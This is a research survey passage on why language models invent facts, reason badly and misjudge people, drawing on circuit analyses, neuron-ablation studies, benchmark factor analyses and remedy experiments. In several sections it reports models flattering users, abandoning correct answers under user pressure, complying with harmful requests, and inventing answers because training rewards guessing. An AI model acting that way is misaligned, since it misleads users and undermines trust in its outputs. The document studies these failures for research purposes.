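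With chain of thought alone, GPT-4o got 39% of MMToM-QA questions and 58% of MuMa-ToM questions wrong. The full system gets about 12% wrong on these benchmarks, so most of the original errors disappeared with the new record. About two thirds of the remaining errors were, like this one, failures to reason about people, which is roughly 8% of all questions. That figure probably underestimates such failures, since some of the errors that disappeared may also have been poor inferences, which a clearer record made easier to avoid.

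### Errors about people and errors about anything

Researchers can test whether an error is specifically social by replacing the person with an object that stores the same information. For example, a camera in Priya's room might stop recording when she leaves. Answering what its last picture shows requires the same attention to time as answering what Priya believes. If a model does equally badly on both questions, understanding minds isn't the problem. The brain studies that Casto and colleagues reviewed used a similar comparison, with an out-of-date photograph, but most tests of language models don't include one.

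By this standard, several of the failures look general. If each person in the story about the pepper were replaced by a camera, the model would still have to work out which camera stopped recording first. Recalling what Alex believed about bookings before the correction is much like recalling what a price list showed before its last update. Gong and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model's written reasoning assumed that Owen knew about a move that happened after he had left the room. Losing track of a changing situation would produce all of these failures, and it also causes errors in long derivations.

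Assuming that everyone is ignorant is also a general kind of error, even though it appears in stories about minds. A model that names the old hiding place even when the character can see the new one resembles Llama 3.2 3B, which rejected nearly every syllogism. Both tend to give one particular answer, so their scores depend on how often that answer is correct in the test.

The example of Karen and the chips is different because the answer depends on how wanting something affects what a person does. A perfect record of her movements doesn't contain that answer, and a camera couldn't take her place in the example because it has no goals. The form of the inference is ordinary, and a doctor uses it to rule out a disease when an expected symptom is missing, but here it relies on knowledge about people.

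Two other failures remain even when the record is correct. In the word game, some models correctly described what the other player didn't know, then chose a word without taking it into account. In Suzgun and colleagues' study, models that could report a stranger's false belief often failed to report the same kind of belief when the user held it.

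## Do the three failures involve the same parts of the network?

If the three failures had a single cause inside the network, switching off one small part might change all of them without affecting grammar. Researchers have tested pieces of this idea. Some have located the parts that a model uses for grammar, logic or judging people, and measured how much those parts overlap. Others have looked for neurons that are more active when a model invents a fact, then raised and lowered their activity to see what else changes.

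Each layer of a language model has two main kinds of component. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, for instance from the subject "keys" to the place where its verb will go. Feedforward blocks then transform the information at each token separately, using thousands of neurons, simple units whose activity is a single number.

### How to find a circuit

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle look for circuits using pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". They score the model on the first prompt, here by the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular ones. Then they run the first prompt again, but replace the activity in one part of the network with its activity on the second prompt. If the score falls, that part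 was carrying information about whether the subject was plural.

Testing every connection this way would take too long, so the researchers estimate the effects:

estimated effect = (activity on the altered prompt − activity on the original prompt) × (change in the score per unit of change in activity)

A part gets a large estimate only if it responds to the difference between the prompts and the answer depends on that response. The connections with the largest estimates form the circuit. To check it, the researchers give everything outside the circuit the activity from the altered prompt and measure how much of the original performance survives:

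F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

Here m is the intact model's score, m_∅ is its score on the altered prompt, and m_C is its score when only the circuit keeps its original activity. If m is 0.8, m_∅ is −0.7 and m_C is 0.6, then F is 1.3/1.5, or 87%. Hanna and colleagues chose the smallest circuit with an F of at least 85%.

This check shows that the circuit is nearly sufficient for the task. Switching parts off shows only that the task needs them, and even that result can be misleading. Many researchers ablate a part by setting its activity to zero, which may be rare in normal use. Performance can then fall because later layers receive abnormal input, even if the task doesn't normally depend on that part.

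### Why little overlap proves little

The usual measure of overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that belong to at least one of them. This measure depends heavily on the sizes of the circuits. On average, the circuit for matching verbs to subjects used 0.71% of a model's connections, and the circuit for recalling the colours of objects on a table used 3.00%. Circuits of these sizes would overlap by only 24% even if the smaller lay entirely inside the larger. A low overlap can still be far above chance, since two random circuits that each used 2% of the connections would overlap by only about 1%.

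The measure also counts every shared connection equally, so two tasks could have a low overlap but depend completely on the few connections they share. They could also share none because the network does the same calculation in two places. A low overlap between grammar and reasoning therefore means little until we know how much two grammar tasks overlap.

Hanna and colleagues made that comparison in five models with between two and eight billion parameters. Their formal tasks covered verb agreement, pronouns, words such as "ever" that need a negative context, plurals of made-up nouns, and categories (a rose is a flower). The functional tasks covered capital cities, choosing a year later than a given one, and three tasks based on short situations, such as recalling which object is in which box. They left out social reasoning because models were generally poor at it, and this method works best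 on tasks that a model can do. They also tested how much of the full model's performance each circuit recovered on the other tasks.

| Circuits compared | Median overlap | Median performance recovered on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal, one functional | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

Circuits for the formal tasks overlapped with each other hardly more than any other circuits did, so these models have no single region for language. Testing each circuit on the other tasks separated the two groups of tasks better, and the separation was clearer still when the researchers built circuits from whole components or neurons instead of connections. But the medians were all low, meaning that most circuits performed poorly on tasks other than their own.

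For the three failures, the differences among the functional tasks matter more. The circuits for the three situation tasks had an average overlap of 0.27, while the circuit for capitals closely resembled only the one for the reverse question, which country a capital belongs to (0.43). This weakly supports the idea that keeping track of a situation relies on shared machinery that recalling a fact does not. The support is weak because in two of the situation tasks the model only has to look up which object is in a box or what colour an object is, in the third it has to name the person who receives something, and in none does it have to say where something is after a move.

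Most of the connections shared by every circuit ran between feedforward blocks, at all depths of the network. A fault in these shared connections could affect factual recall, reasoning and social judgment together. But it would also affect grammar, so it is unlikely to explain errors in grammatical prose.

### Brain-scan tests for language models

Neuroscientists locate a person's language areas with a short test called a localiser. They scan the person reading sentences and lists of made-up words, and pick out the areas that respond more to the sentences. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) adapted this test for language models, using 240 sentences and 240 lists of made-up words, each 12 words long. They recorded the output of every layer and selected the 1% of units whose response was most reliably stronger for sentences. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32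 layers with 4,096 units each, that is about 1,300 units.

Setting these units to zero severely impaired the models' language. Asked to continue "The quick brown fox", Mistral 7B mostly repeated the word "fool". It correctly wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when the same number of randomly chosen units were set to zero instead. Across ten models, zeroing just 0.125% of the units clearly lowered scores on grammar tests, including BLiMP.

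The researchers then tried two more localisers from neuroscience. For reasoning, they compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. For theory of mind, they compared ten stories about false beliefs with ten about out-of-date photographs, maps or signs. If the localisers worked, ablating the parts identified for reasoning should most reduce performance on difficult mathematics problems, and ablating those identified for theory of mind should most reduce performance on false-belief questions. Only three of ten models showed the expected pattern for reasoning, and only four did for theory of mind.

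That inconsistency may reflect the test more than the models. Twenty stories are enough to find the theory of mind network in a person, but they were not designed for language models, and the researchers checked each ability with only one benchmark. None of the models had more than 13 billion parameters.

Hanna and colleagues also doubt the result for language. A few units in a typical model are up to 20 times as active as others in the same layer, and even rounding their values can ruin the model. If the localiser picked out such units, zeroing them would ruin the model's language even if they had nothing to do with language. Random selections would mostly miss them, so the comparison with random units doesn't rule this out. The objection is strong against the ablation but weaker against the selection, because AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by a statistic that accounts for how much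 each one varies. That should reduce the advantage of units whose activations are merely large.

In an account from EPFL, AlKhamissi's university in Switzerland, the researchers compare this damage to a stroke that severely impairs language and leaves everything else intact. AlKhamissi and colleagues are more careful in the paper, where they write that a model without its language units can't understand its input and so can't do any task given in words. Kean and colleagues could test S.A. and G.S. with numbers and shapes, but a text-only model can only receive problems as text. So if a model fails a logic question after such damage, that isn't evidence that logic and language use the same parts.

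### Damage that imitates aphasia

People with Broca's aphasia speak in halting fragments, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense. Fluent language models that invent facts can be compared with the second group. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports an attempt to produce both conditions in 11 models by switching off attention heads.

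Each model told the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, two tasks from a large database of speech by people with and without aphasia. A classifier trained on those transcripts and on examples of machine gibberish then classified the answers. A search program first switched off each head alone and ranked the heads by how much more the answer resembled the target type. It then switched off increasing numbers of heads together until the classifier gave the target type a probability above 50%. Finally, it restored every head that did not have to be off to keep the probability above that threshold.

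The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target, and produced gibberish in the other 12. With 101 heads switched off, Llama 2 13B could still generate a claim to know Cinderella, but its story became "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me."

The paper's own results cast doubt on its interpretation of such sets of heads as discrete circuits for language functions. For the same model and task, the Broca and Wernicke sets shared a median of 54% of the smaller set's heads, and the total number of shared heads was three times the number expected by chance. Heads that pushed an answer towards one type usually pushed it towards the other too. On new prompts, the damaged models showed the intended type in only 1 of 184 answers. The program had chosen heads by how the classifier labelled a single answer, so it may just have found a combination that produced that label.

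The damage did affect other tasks, and not only language tasks. On two sets of general knowledge questions, the log probability of the right answer fell by a median of 0.89, which multiplies the probability by e^(−0.89), or about 0.41. The experiment can't show whether the models lost the facts, the ability to read the questions, or both.

Steering gave more consistent results. The researchers subtracted a model's average activity when reading healthy speakers' transcripts from its average activity when reading patients' transcripts, then added the result to an intact model's activity as it wrote. On new prompts, at least one of two experts recognised the intended type of impairment in about 64% of the answers that weren't gibberish. The Broca and Wernicke patterns pointed in nearly the same direction (their median cosine similarity was between 0.79 and 0.90, where 1 means identical), but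 the small difference was enough to distinguish them. So the impairments are separable in these models, although they share most of their underlying mechanism.

Researchers disagree about whether damaged models resemble patients. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* cites Yang and colleagues, who reproduced individual patients' patterns of error in naming pictures. It also cites Roll and colleagues, who found that the errors of damaged language models did not resemble clinical aphasia and concluded that brains and models are organised differently.

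The comparison with Wernicke's aphasia also fits invented facts poorly. The sentence about Marie Curie's third Nobel Prize is orderly, relevant and easy to follow, and its only fault is that it is false. The model that wrote it is also undamaged. Lesions can reveal what an ability needs, but a missing part can't explain why an intact network answers one question correctly and invents the answer to the next.

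### Separate neurons for logic and for people

Larger models show more clearly how reasoning divides. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They also used pairs of prompts. In a formal pair, 86 + 15 becomes 86 + 16. In a social pair, the model has to say how Ali feels after either winning or losing a competition.

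For each task, they took the 0.1% of neurons with the largest estimated effects. The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Then, while the model did one task, they disrupted another task's neurons by giving those neurons the activity they would have had on the altered prompt. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

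| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The small loss outside language is partly a product of the method. "Ali just won" and "Ali just lost" have the same grammar, so swapping the activity of neurons that track grammar between them should change little. But Han and colleagues also set the neurons to zero in one of the models, Qwen2.5 32B, and the losses outside language were still below one point. They then zeroed a larger set of language neurons and asked the same model about a rubber band left in a hot car. The grammar of its answer broke down, but the physics remained correct. When they zeroed the neurons for physical reasoning instead, the answer was grammatical but the physics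 was wrong. This is a double dissociation, but it is a single example from one model.

The evidence is weakest for a separate social domain. Its neurons overlapped less with one another than those of any other domain, and the difference between 7.9 and 2.0 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.074).

Han and colleagues showed that similar wording in the prompts could not explain the four groups, but they did not rule out similar wording in the answers. They also measured each neuron's effect at the last token before the answer. Some "social" neurons may therefore help to produce words like "joyful", and some "formal" ones may help to produce numbers. This is unlikely to explain all of the grouping, because formal tasks grouped together even though some required numbers and others a yes or no.

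Much of the difference between these results and those of Hanna and colleagues comes from how much of the network each study included. Hanna and colleagues included enough to recover 85% of performance, while Han and colleagues mainly compared the most influential 0.1% of neurons. When they widened this to 5%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them. Larger sets overlap more by chance, but the pattern also suggests that the most influential neurons are specialised, while many less influential ones serve several kinds of task. The choice of tasks matters too. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports more sharing within grammar, but it compared kinds of agreement with one another, while Hanna and colleagues' formal tasks ranged from agreement to knowing that roses are flowers.

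The separation of logic from social reasoning is evidence against a single faulty part that serves only those two abilities, but it is weaker evidence against a shared cause of their failures. Han and colleagues used only items that the models got right, so they mapped the parts that produce correct answers. A model might misjudge where Priya will look because it passed a muddled version of the story to neurons that would otherwise have produced the right answer. Only one of the nine social tasks was about belief, and nobody leaves the room in that task. Ali sees a candle in a bakery, and the model has to say whether Ali believes or doubts that it is there. The study's four domains also did not include recall of facts.

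Mahowald and colleagues suggested that separate modules might improve functional competence. According to Han and colleagues, AlKhamissi's group later built models with such modules, each specialised to match a brain network. This preserved reasoning performance and made the models easier to interpret and steer. If bad inferences came mainly from a lack of separation, performance should have improved.

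### Neurons that predict invented facts

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, asked six open models each trivia question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong without ever declining to answer. They measured the size of each neuron's output relative to the total output of its feedforward block while the model wrote the key words of its answer. They then trained a classifier on these measurements to tell true answers from false ones, with a penalty that made it use as few neurons as possible.

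The classifiers needed between 0.001% and 0.035% of a model's neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, that is about 35 out of 348,160. On new trivia questions, the classifiers identified false answers with 70% to 84% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Classifiers with the same number of random neurons reached 56% to 68%, so some of the information is spread widely through the network. The chosen neurons also worked on biomedical questions and, in most of the models, on questions about things that don't exist, such as an imaginary medicine. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on questions about nonexistent things was only 43%.

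To see what these "H-Neurons" do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activity by factors from 0 to 3. In four other tests, they measured how often the models accepted a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), followed misleading information in the prompt, gave up a correct answer when a user objected, or complied with a harmful request. All four behaviors generally became more common as the factor increased. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons drive "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety.

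The average slope was about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If these slopes are in percentage points per unit of the scaling factor, raising activity from zero to triple its normal level would increase compliance by only 7 to 9 points. Some curves also dipped. As the factor rose, Gemma 3 4B gave in to objecting users more often at first, then less often.

This is the closest anyone has reported to a common switch. It connects invented facts with accepting invalid premises, which also misled AI agents in scientific tasks, and with giving in to the kind of user pressure that made Llama 3.2 3B abandon facts it held. But the evidence doesn't cover all three failures, because none of the four tests involves deciding whether a conclusion follows from true premises or working out what an absent person believes. Giving in to a user isn't a misjudgment of what the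 user thinks either, since a model can represent that correctly and still wrongly agree.

Over-compliance may also be the wrong name. Gao and colleagues found that the same neurons predicted false answers in the pretrained versions of the models, which had not yet been trained to please users, and that later training changed these neurons less than most others. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that invented facts originate in pretraining. A tendency to continue with whatever the text takes for granted would explain the results both before and after the later training.

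Questions that a model always gets wrong are probably about more obscure subjects than those it always gets right. Some H-Neurons may therefore respond to unfamiliar subjects, as the features for unknown names do in other models, rather than to the act of inventing an answer.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, with stricter labels and three sets of questions. Again, the neurons they found predicted false answers, very well for biomedical questions but only slightly better than chance for questions people had typed into a search engine. Other neurons could also predict false answers, since 19 of the 22 neurons that the classifiers selected in Gemma were strongly correlated with neurons they had left out.

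The penalty on using many neurons explains why. Suppose someone wants to predict rain from a hundred barometers in the same town, with a penalty for each one used. The best-scoring method will keep one or two and drop the rest, although the others give almost the same readings, and it might keep different ones if the past readings were slightly different. When Cavus and colleagues changed the penalty to one that spreads weight over similar neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection remained among the top-ranked neurons. No neuron appeared in the selections for all three sets of questions. Less than 0.1% of the neurons are therefore enough for a prediction, but many more may be involved in inventing facts.

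Switching the neurons off had little effect. Gemma's accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% when the researchers switched off random neurons in the same layers. The theory also doesn't explain why accuracy fell, since removing a source of false answers should not make a model less accurate. One possible reason is that Cavus and colleagues marked refusals as wrong, so a model that guessed less would lose the points from its lucky guesses. They tested only factual accuracy, so the evidence linking these neurons to agreement with false premises or insistent users still comes from Gao and colleagues' experiments.

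## Do the failures rise and fall together across models and remedies?

Researchers can also study errors by comparing the behavior of many models. If invented facts, false reasoning and social misjudgments had one cause, all three should become less common as developers weakened that cause, and a remedy for one should reduce the others.

This comparison is better at ruling out a common cause than at confirming one, because nearly everything about language models improved between 2023 and 2026. The direction of a change matters more than its speed. If two failures share a cause, weakening that cause might reduce one faster than the other, since one may depend on it more, but it should not make either worse.

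### Fifty findings, tested again

Queen and Zou made the broadest comparison over time, retesting 50 widely cited findings on 20 models from eight developers. The original papers date from late 2022 to late 2025, according to Gubailovsky's article *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more* in the Russian magazine TechInsider.

For each finding, Queen and Zou fitted a trend to the size of the effect by release date and took the trend's value on 30 September 2026. They compared this with the original result:

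relative effect = effect in September 2026 / effect in the original paper

A value of 1 means the effect is as strong as before, and 0 means it has disappeared. A finding counts as expired if its value is 0.2 or less. Of the 50 findings, 22 (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, 8 (16%) persisted and 3 (6%) had become stronger.

One outdated finding concerns false references. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. If the finding is only that percentage, it no longer holds once the rate falls to 11%. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented citations, though some other models still did.

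The next table groups some of the findings by the failure they most resemble.

| Finding | Closest failure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Models cite works that don't exist | Invented facts | Expired |
| Models invent facts about niche subjects | Invented facts | Weakened |
| Models recommend software packages that don't exist | Invented facts | Weakened |
| Models miscount letters | False reasoning | Expired |
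| Models make errors in arithmetic in other number bases | False reasoning | Expired |
| Models fail questions that combine two facts | False reasoning | Weakened |
| Models drop a correct answer when a user objects | Dealing with people | Expired |
| Models reveal private details in meeting summaries | Dealing with people | Expired |
| Models' praise follows the user's preference | Dealing with people | Strengthened |

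Invented citations have nearly disappeared, but invented facts about niche subjects have not, even though the two look like the same failure. One likely reason is that a model writing a literature review can cite only famous works. When someone asks about an obscure subject, the model has to recall a rare fact or decline to answer.

Expired findings are about equally common in reasoning (five of nine) and in what Queen and Zou call sycophancy and deception (six of eleven). These numbers are too small to show whether the two failures are falling together. If the nine reasoning findings were a random sample, the true share of expired findings could be anywhere from about 21% to 86%. Queen and Zou describe the expired findings as mostly failures of capability, and those that persist as mostly matters of preference and judgment. Each of the three failures includes findings of both kinds.

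Flattery is the clearest case of failures moving in opposite directions. Newer models are less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objects, but their praise depends more on the user's preference than older models' praise did. Abandoning the answer and tailoring the praise both please the user, so a general tendency to please that simply grew or shrank can't explain both changes. Developers may have trained models to stand firm on facts without changing how they respond to matters of taste.

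Flattery and giving in to a user are different failures from misjudging where Priya will look for her keys. The meeting summaries are closer to that misjudgment, because the model has to work out who should learn what. The finding about them no longer holds, but we can't tell from a single result how social reasoning in general has changed.

The choice of findings probably exaggerates how fast models improve. Researchers tend to publish the most striking failures they find, and a striking failure in one model will usually look milder in 20 others, even if nobody has fixed anything. Developers also have more reason to fix a widely cited failure, and the original prompts may have entered the training text of later models.

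A fitted trend can also hide differences between models. If half of the newest models invented 20% of their citations and the other half invented none, the average would be 10%, and the finding about citations would still count as expired. Queen and Zou acknowledge that an effect can remain strong in some models after the finding has expired.

A lower error rate also doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors in the world. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audits 111 million references in 2.5 million research papers and conservatively estimates that 146,932 invented citations appeared in 2025 alone, spread thinly over many papers. That number depends on how often models invent citations and how much people use the models. If the rate fell to a fifth while use grew tenfold, the number of invented citations would double.

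### A general factor in the scores

Another way to look for a common cause is to check whether models that do well on one test also do well on others. Psychologists have done this with people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that scores on different mental tests were positively correlated and proposed a general ability behind them. Put simply, if scores are on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, model i's score on test j is:

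score = λ_j × g_i + u_ij

Here g_i is the model's level on the general factor. The loading, λ_j, measures how strongly the test depends on that factor, and u_ij is the part of the score specific to this model and test. The correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 have a correlation of 0.72. The factor accounts for λ_j² of the variation in scores on a test, or 81% and 64% for these two.

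Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), applied this kind of analysis to 591 models and 12 tests of mathematics, knowledge, reading and common sense. All the correlations were positive, averaging 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation. They had expected four narrower abilities beneath it, but that version of the analysis gave impossible values. A single factor didn't fit well either, so their final version added a smaller factor for knowledge and reading.

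Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors in the performance of 29 models on 27 tasks, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. BLiMP, a grammar test built from sentence pairs, loaded 0.80 on language modelling and −0.09 on reasoning. Those two factors correlated at only 0.22, with an uncertainty range that included zero.

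Models that had learned to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). Three of the four language modelling tasks measured how well a model predicts ordinary text, and teaching a model to answer questions moves it away from that task. The training may therefore have lowered these scores without harming the models' grammar.

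In the same analysis, TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, surprisingly grouped with mathematics and other reasoning tasks, while a test of recalling facts grouped with comprehension. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) examined 858 questions from six tests and found that TruthfulQA formed its own factor, separate from school mathematics. This later result deserves more weight, because Burnell and colleagues' model fitted their data poorly, as they expected with so few systems. Even so, a model fails TruthfulQA by repeating a popular misconception, which is different from inventing a fact, such as a prize for Marie Curie.

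Newer studies with more models still find a large general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one that accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten tests. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, finds that one component accounts for about half the variation in a wider set of tests. A second, much smaller component is associated with better scores on tasks in which models act as agents and worse scores on tasks involving vision or advanced mathematics. The models that score highest on it are all Anthropic's Claude models, which is why the title refers to "Claudiness".

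Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, examined whether the general factor has changed. On four tests of knowledge, mathematics and code, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. The drop might mean that abilities have begun to separate, but the later group had only four models, and with so few, even unrelated scores would give a large first component. Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

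### Why one factor doesn't imply one mechanism

Release dates alone could produce much of this pattern. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between 17 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. Suppose scores on two unrelated abilities each correlate at 0.85 with release date, because developers work on both every year. The two scores will then correlate at about 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.72. Epoch AI warns that tests covering a wide range of release dates will tend to show higher correlations for this reason.

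A general factor can also appear without any trend over time. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out that tests correlate if each draws on a sample of many small, independent abilities. If there are 100 such abilities, each equally variable, and each test adds up 60 of them chosen at random, any two tests will share about 36. Their correlation will therefore be about 36/60, or 0.6. A factor analysis would yield a strong general factor, although none of the 100 abilities is general.

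Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic focused on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

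If the three failures share one cause, training a model only against bad inferences should also improve its factual recall and its scores on false-belief tests, but if they have separate causes, it shouldn't. We can't tell which is true by comparing finished models, because each developer has usually worked on all three at once.

Neither Ilić and Gignac nor Burnell and colleagues included a false-belief task or gave credit for declining to answer. Their factors describe how often models are right, but a model that is right more often can still invent more facts. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, is right more often than Gemini 4 Argon but also invents more.

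### Reasoning training and its side effects

Experiments with remedies come closer to changing one thing at a time. Reasoning training has made models much better at long problems. It has also made them better at recognizing when characters hold false beliefs, although some early reasoning models then wrongly assumed that well-informed characters were ignorant. But at first it made models invent facts more often.

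In April 2025 OpenAI published figures for its new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, in the system card that accompanied their release. On PersonQA, the company's own set of questions about public figures, both invented more than the older reasoning model o1:

| Model | Right | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI noted that o3 made more claims overall, so it made both more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones. If both columns are shares of all the questions, o1 answered about 63% of them and o3 about 92%. Of the additional 29 percentage points, 12 were right answers and 17 were wrong. We would expect this if o3 simply answered questions that o1 would have declined. Answering more questions doesn't explain the results for o4-mini, which got fewer questions right than o1 and three times as many wrong. OpenAI attributed those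 results to smaller models having less knowledge of the world.

These models differ in more than their reasoning training, so their scores don't isolate its effect. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) tested that effect more directly. It trained small open models on mathematics problems with checkable answers, then gave them solvable problems that had been altered to make them unanswerable. One might read, "Tom had some marbles and lost three. How many are left?" The right response is "I don't know". After ordinary reinforcement learning, the models' refusal rates fell by more than 80%, and they invented answers instead.

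Kalai and colleagues described the same incentive in tests, where a refusal never earns credit. Here the reward directly changes the network, so training strengthens the habit of answering, whether or not the model can tell when a problem is faulty.

The proposed remedy was to make about 10% of the training problems unanswerable and reward the model for saying so. This restored much of the models' willingness to decline, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. A simple calculation shows why a small share might be enough. Suppose a model puts the chance that a problem is unanswerable at u, and its chance of solving the problem, if there is a solution, at s. Then:

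average reward for answering = (1 − u) × s

average reward for declining = u

If u is 10%, declining earns more whenever s is below about 11%. A model that can't tell faulty problems from sound ones would learn to decline those it is very unlikely to solve, including some hard problems that do have answers. That is a real drawback if the aim is to prove new theorems.

The added training problems were all mathematical, but the restored caution carried over to questions about facts. This is the best evidence here that invented facts and false reasoning have something in common. In both cases the model either answers or declines, and training can change which it does for both at once. But declining to answer a faulty problem doesn't improve a model's reasoning on a sound one, and the experiment didn't test false beliefs.

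Reasoning training no longer has a predictable effect on how often models invent facts. GPT-5-mini, a later reasoning model, gave far fewer wrong answers than o4-mini on SimpleQA, mainly because it declined to answer more often. Among the leading models of autumn 2026, hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience ranged from 4% to about 70%. So the hallucination "tax" on reasoning models seems to come from what developers reward, and developers can avoid most of it without giving up long chains of thought.

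### Search and other outside help

Retrieval has a narrower effect. Fan and colleagues found that it reduces invented facts, but searching documents can't establish where Priya last saw her keys. Similarly, a theorem prover can stop a model from judging an argument by its subject, and a program that tracks who has seen what can improve answers about beliefs, but neither supplies facts such as how many prizes Curie won.

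Three failures with three different remedies could still have one cause. These tools do part of the model's work and leave the network unchanged, so a tool that helps with only one failure is weak evidence against a common cause. Similarly, a hearing aid doesn't improve a person's eyesight, even if a single illness damaged both. Changes to the training itself are more informative.

Search could also appear to improve reasoning when it has only supplied better facts. Suppose that answering a question requires one correct fact and one correct inference, and that a model gets the fact right 80% of the time and the inference right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the model answers 72% of such questions correctly. If a search engine then raises its accuracy on facts to 95%, it answers 85.5% correctly, although its reasoning has not improved.

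### Errors that feed later errors

Failures can also occur together because one produces another, since a model's mistakes become part of the text that it continues.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with questions such as whether 9,677 is a prime number. It is, but GPT-4 answered no, then justified this by claiming that 13 × 745 = 9,677 (the product is 9,685). When asked separately whether 9,677 is divisible by 13, it correctly answered no. Across three kinds of question, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own false claims when shown them separately, and ChatGPT recognised 67%.

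GPT-4 could therefore reject the claim it had just made. It had answered "no" before working through the problem, and the most plausible continuation was a reason for "no", so an unsupported conclusion led to an invented fact. Telling the models to think step by step before answering helped. Reasoning models now do this by default, so we can't use the 2023 rates to judge current models.

Factual errors can also lead to errors in reasoning. In *PHRBENCH* (2026), researchers at the National University of Singapore and elsewhere added either a true or a false statement to each of 460 questions on chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. Some false statements contradicted a rule of the subject, and others misreported the conditions of the problem or introduced an outdated theory. The researchers made 3,900 versions with false statements and gave them to 18 models, sampling ten responses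 to each.

The false statements reduced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average. The researchers conclude that stronger models are more vulnerable, since these lost more points. But stronger models also had more right answers to lose, so the last column of this table, calculated from the published accuracies, gives a fairer comparison:

| Model | Accuracy with a true statement | With a false statement | Share of right answers lost |
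|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 52.2% | 44.2% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.2% | 31.9% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.4% | 40.9% | 15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.0% | 43.8% | 5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 58.2% | 47.4% | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.6% | 44.7% | 27% |

The difference between the small and large models disappears in the Qwen2.5 family but remains in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, so larger models do seem somewhat more vulnerable. A model that makes better use of its prompt may also be more influenced by false information in it.

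Accuracy also depended on the kind of false statement. Misreported conditions lowered it the most, while outdated theories left it at about 98% of its normal level. Perhaps models can set aside a discredited theory because they have read why it is wrong, but have no independent way to check the conditions of a made-up problem.

The researchers also sorted responses by whether the model accepted the false statement, worked around it, or identified and corrected it. Corrections became more common with model size, rising from 7.6% of responses in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 26.5% in the largest. Models that corrected the statement could still answer wrongly. Qwen3 235B corrected it in 39% of its responses, but only 25% of its responses contained both a correction and the right answer.

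GPT-5.2 explicitly corrected the false statement in 3.7% of its responses. But its responses averaged about 45 tokens, barely two sentences, which left little room to object. A model that rejected the statement without saying so would also appear to have worked around it. So this result is a poor estimate of what a leading model in late 2026 would do with time to reason, though it is relevant to systems that pass short answers from one model to another.

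Accepting a false statement and making a faulty inference are still different faults. Suppose a model states that Marie Curie won three Nobel Prizes and Linus Pauling won two, and concludes that Curie won more. The conclusion is false, because each won two, but it follows from what the model stated. A test that marks only the final answer would count this as a reasoning failure, and would show improved reasoning once the model learned the right number. To tell whether the reasoning has changed, a tester has to check each step against the steps before it.

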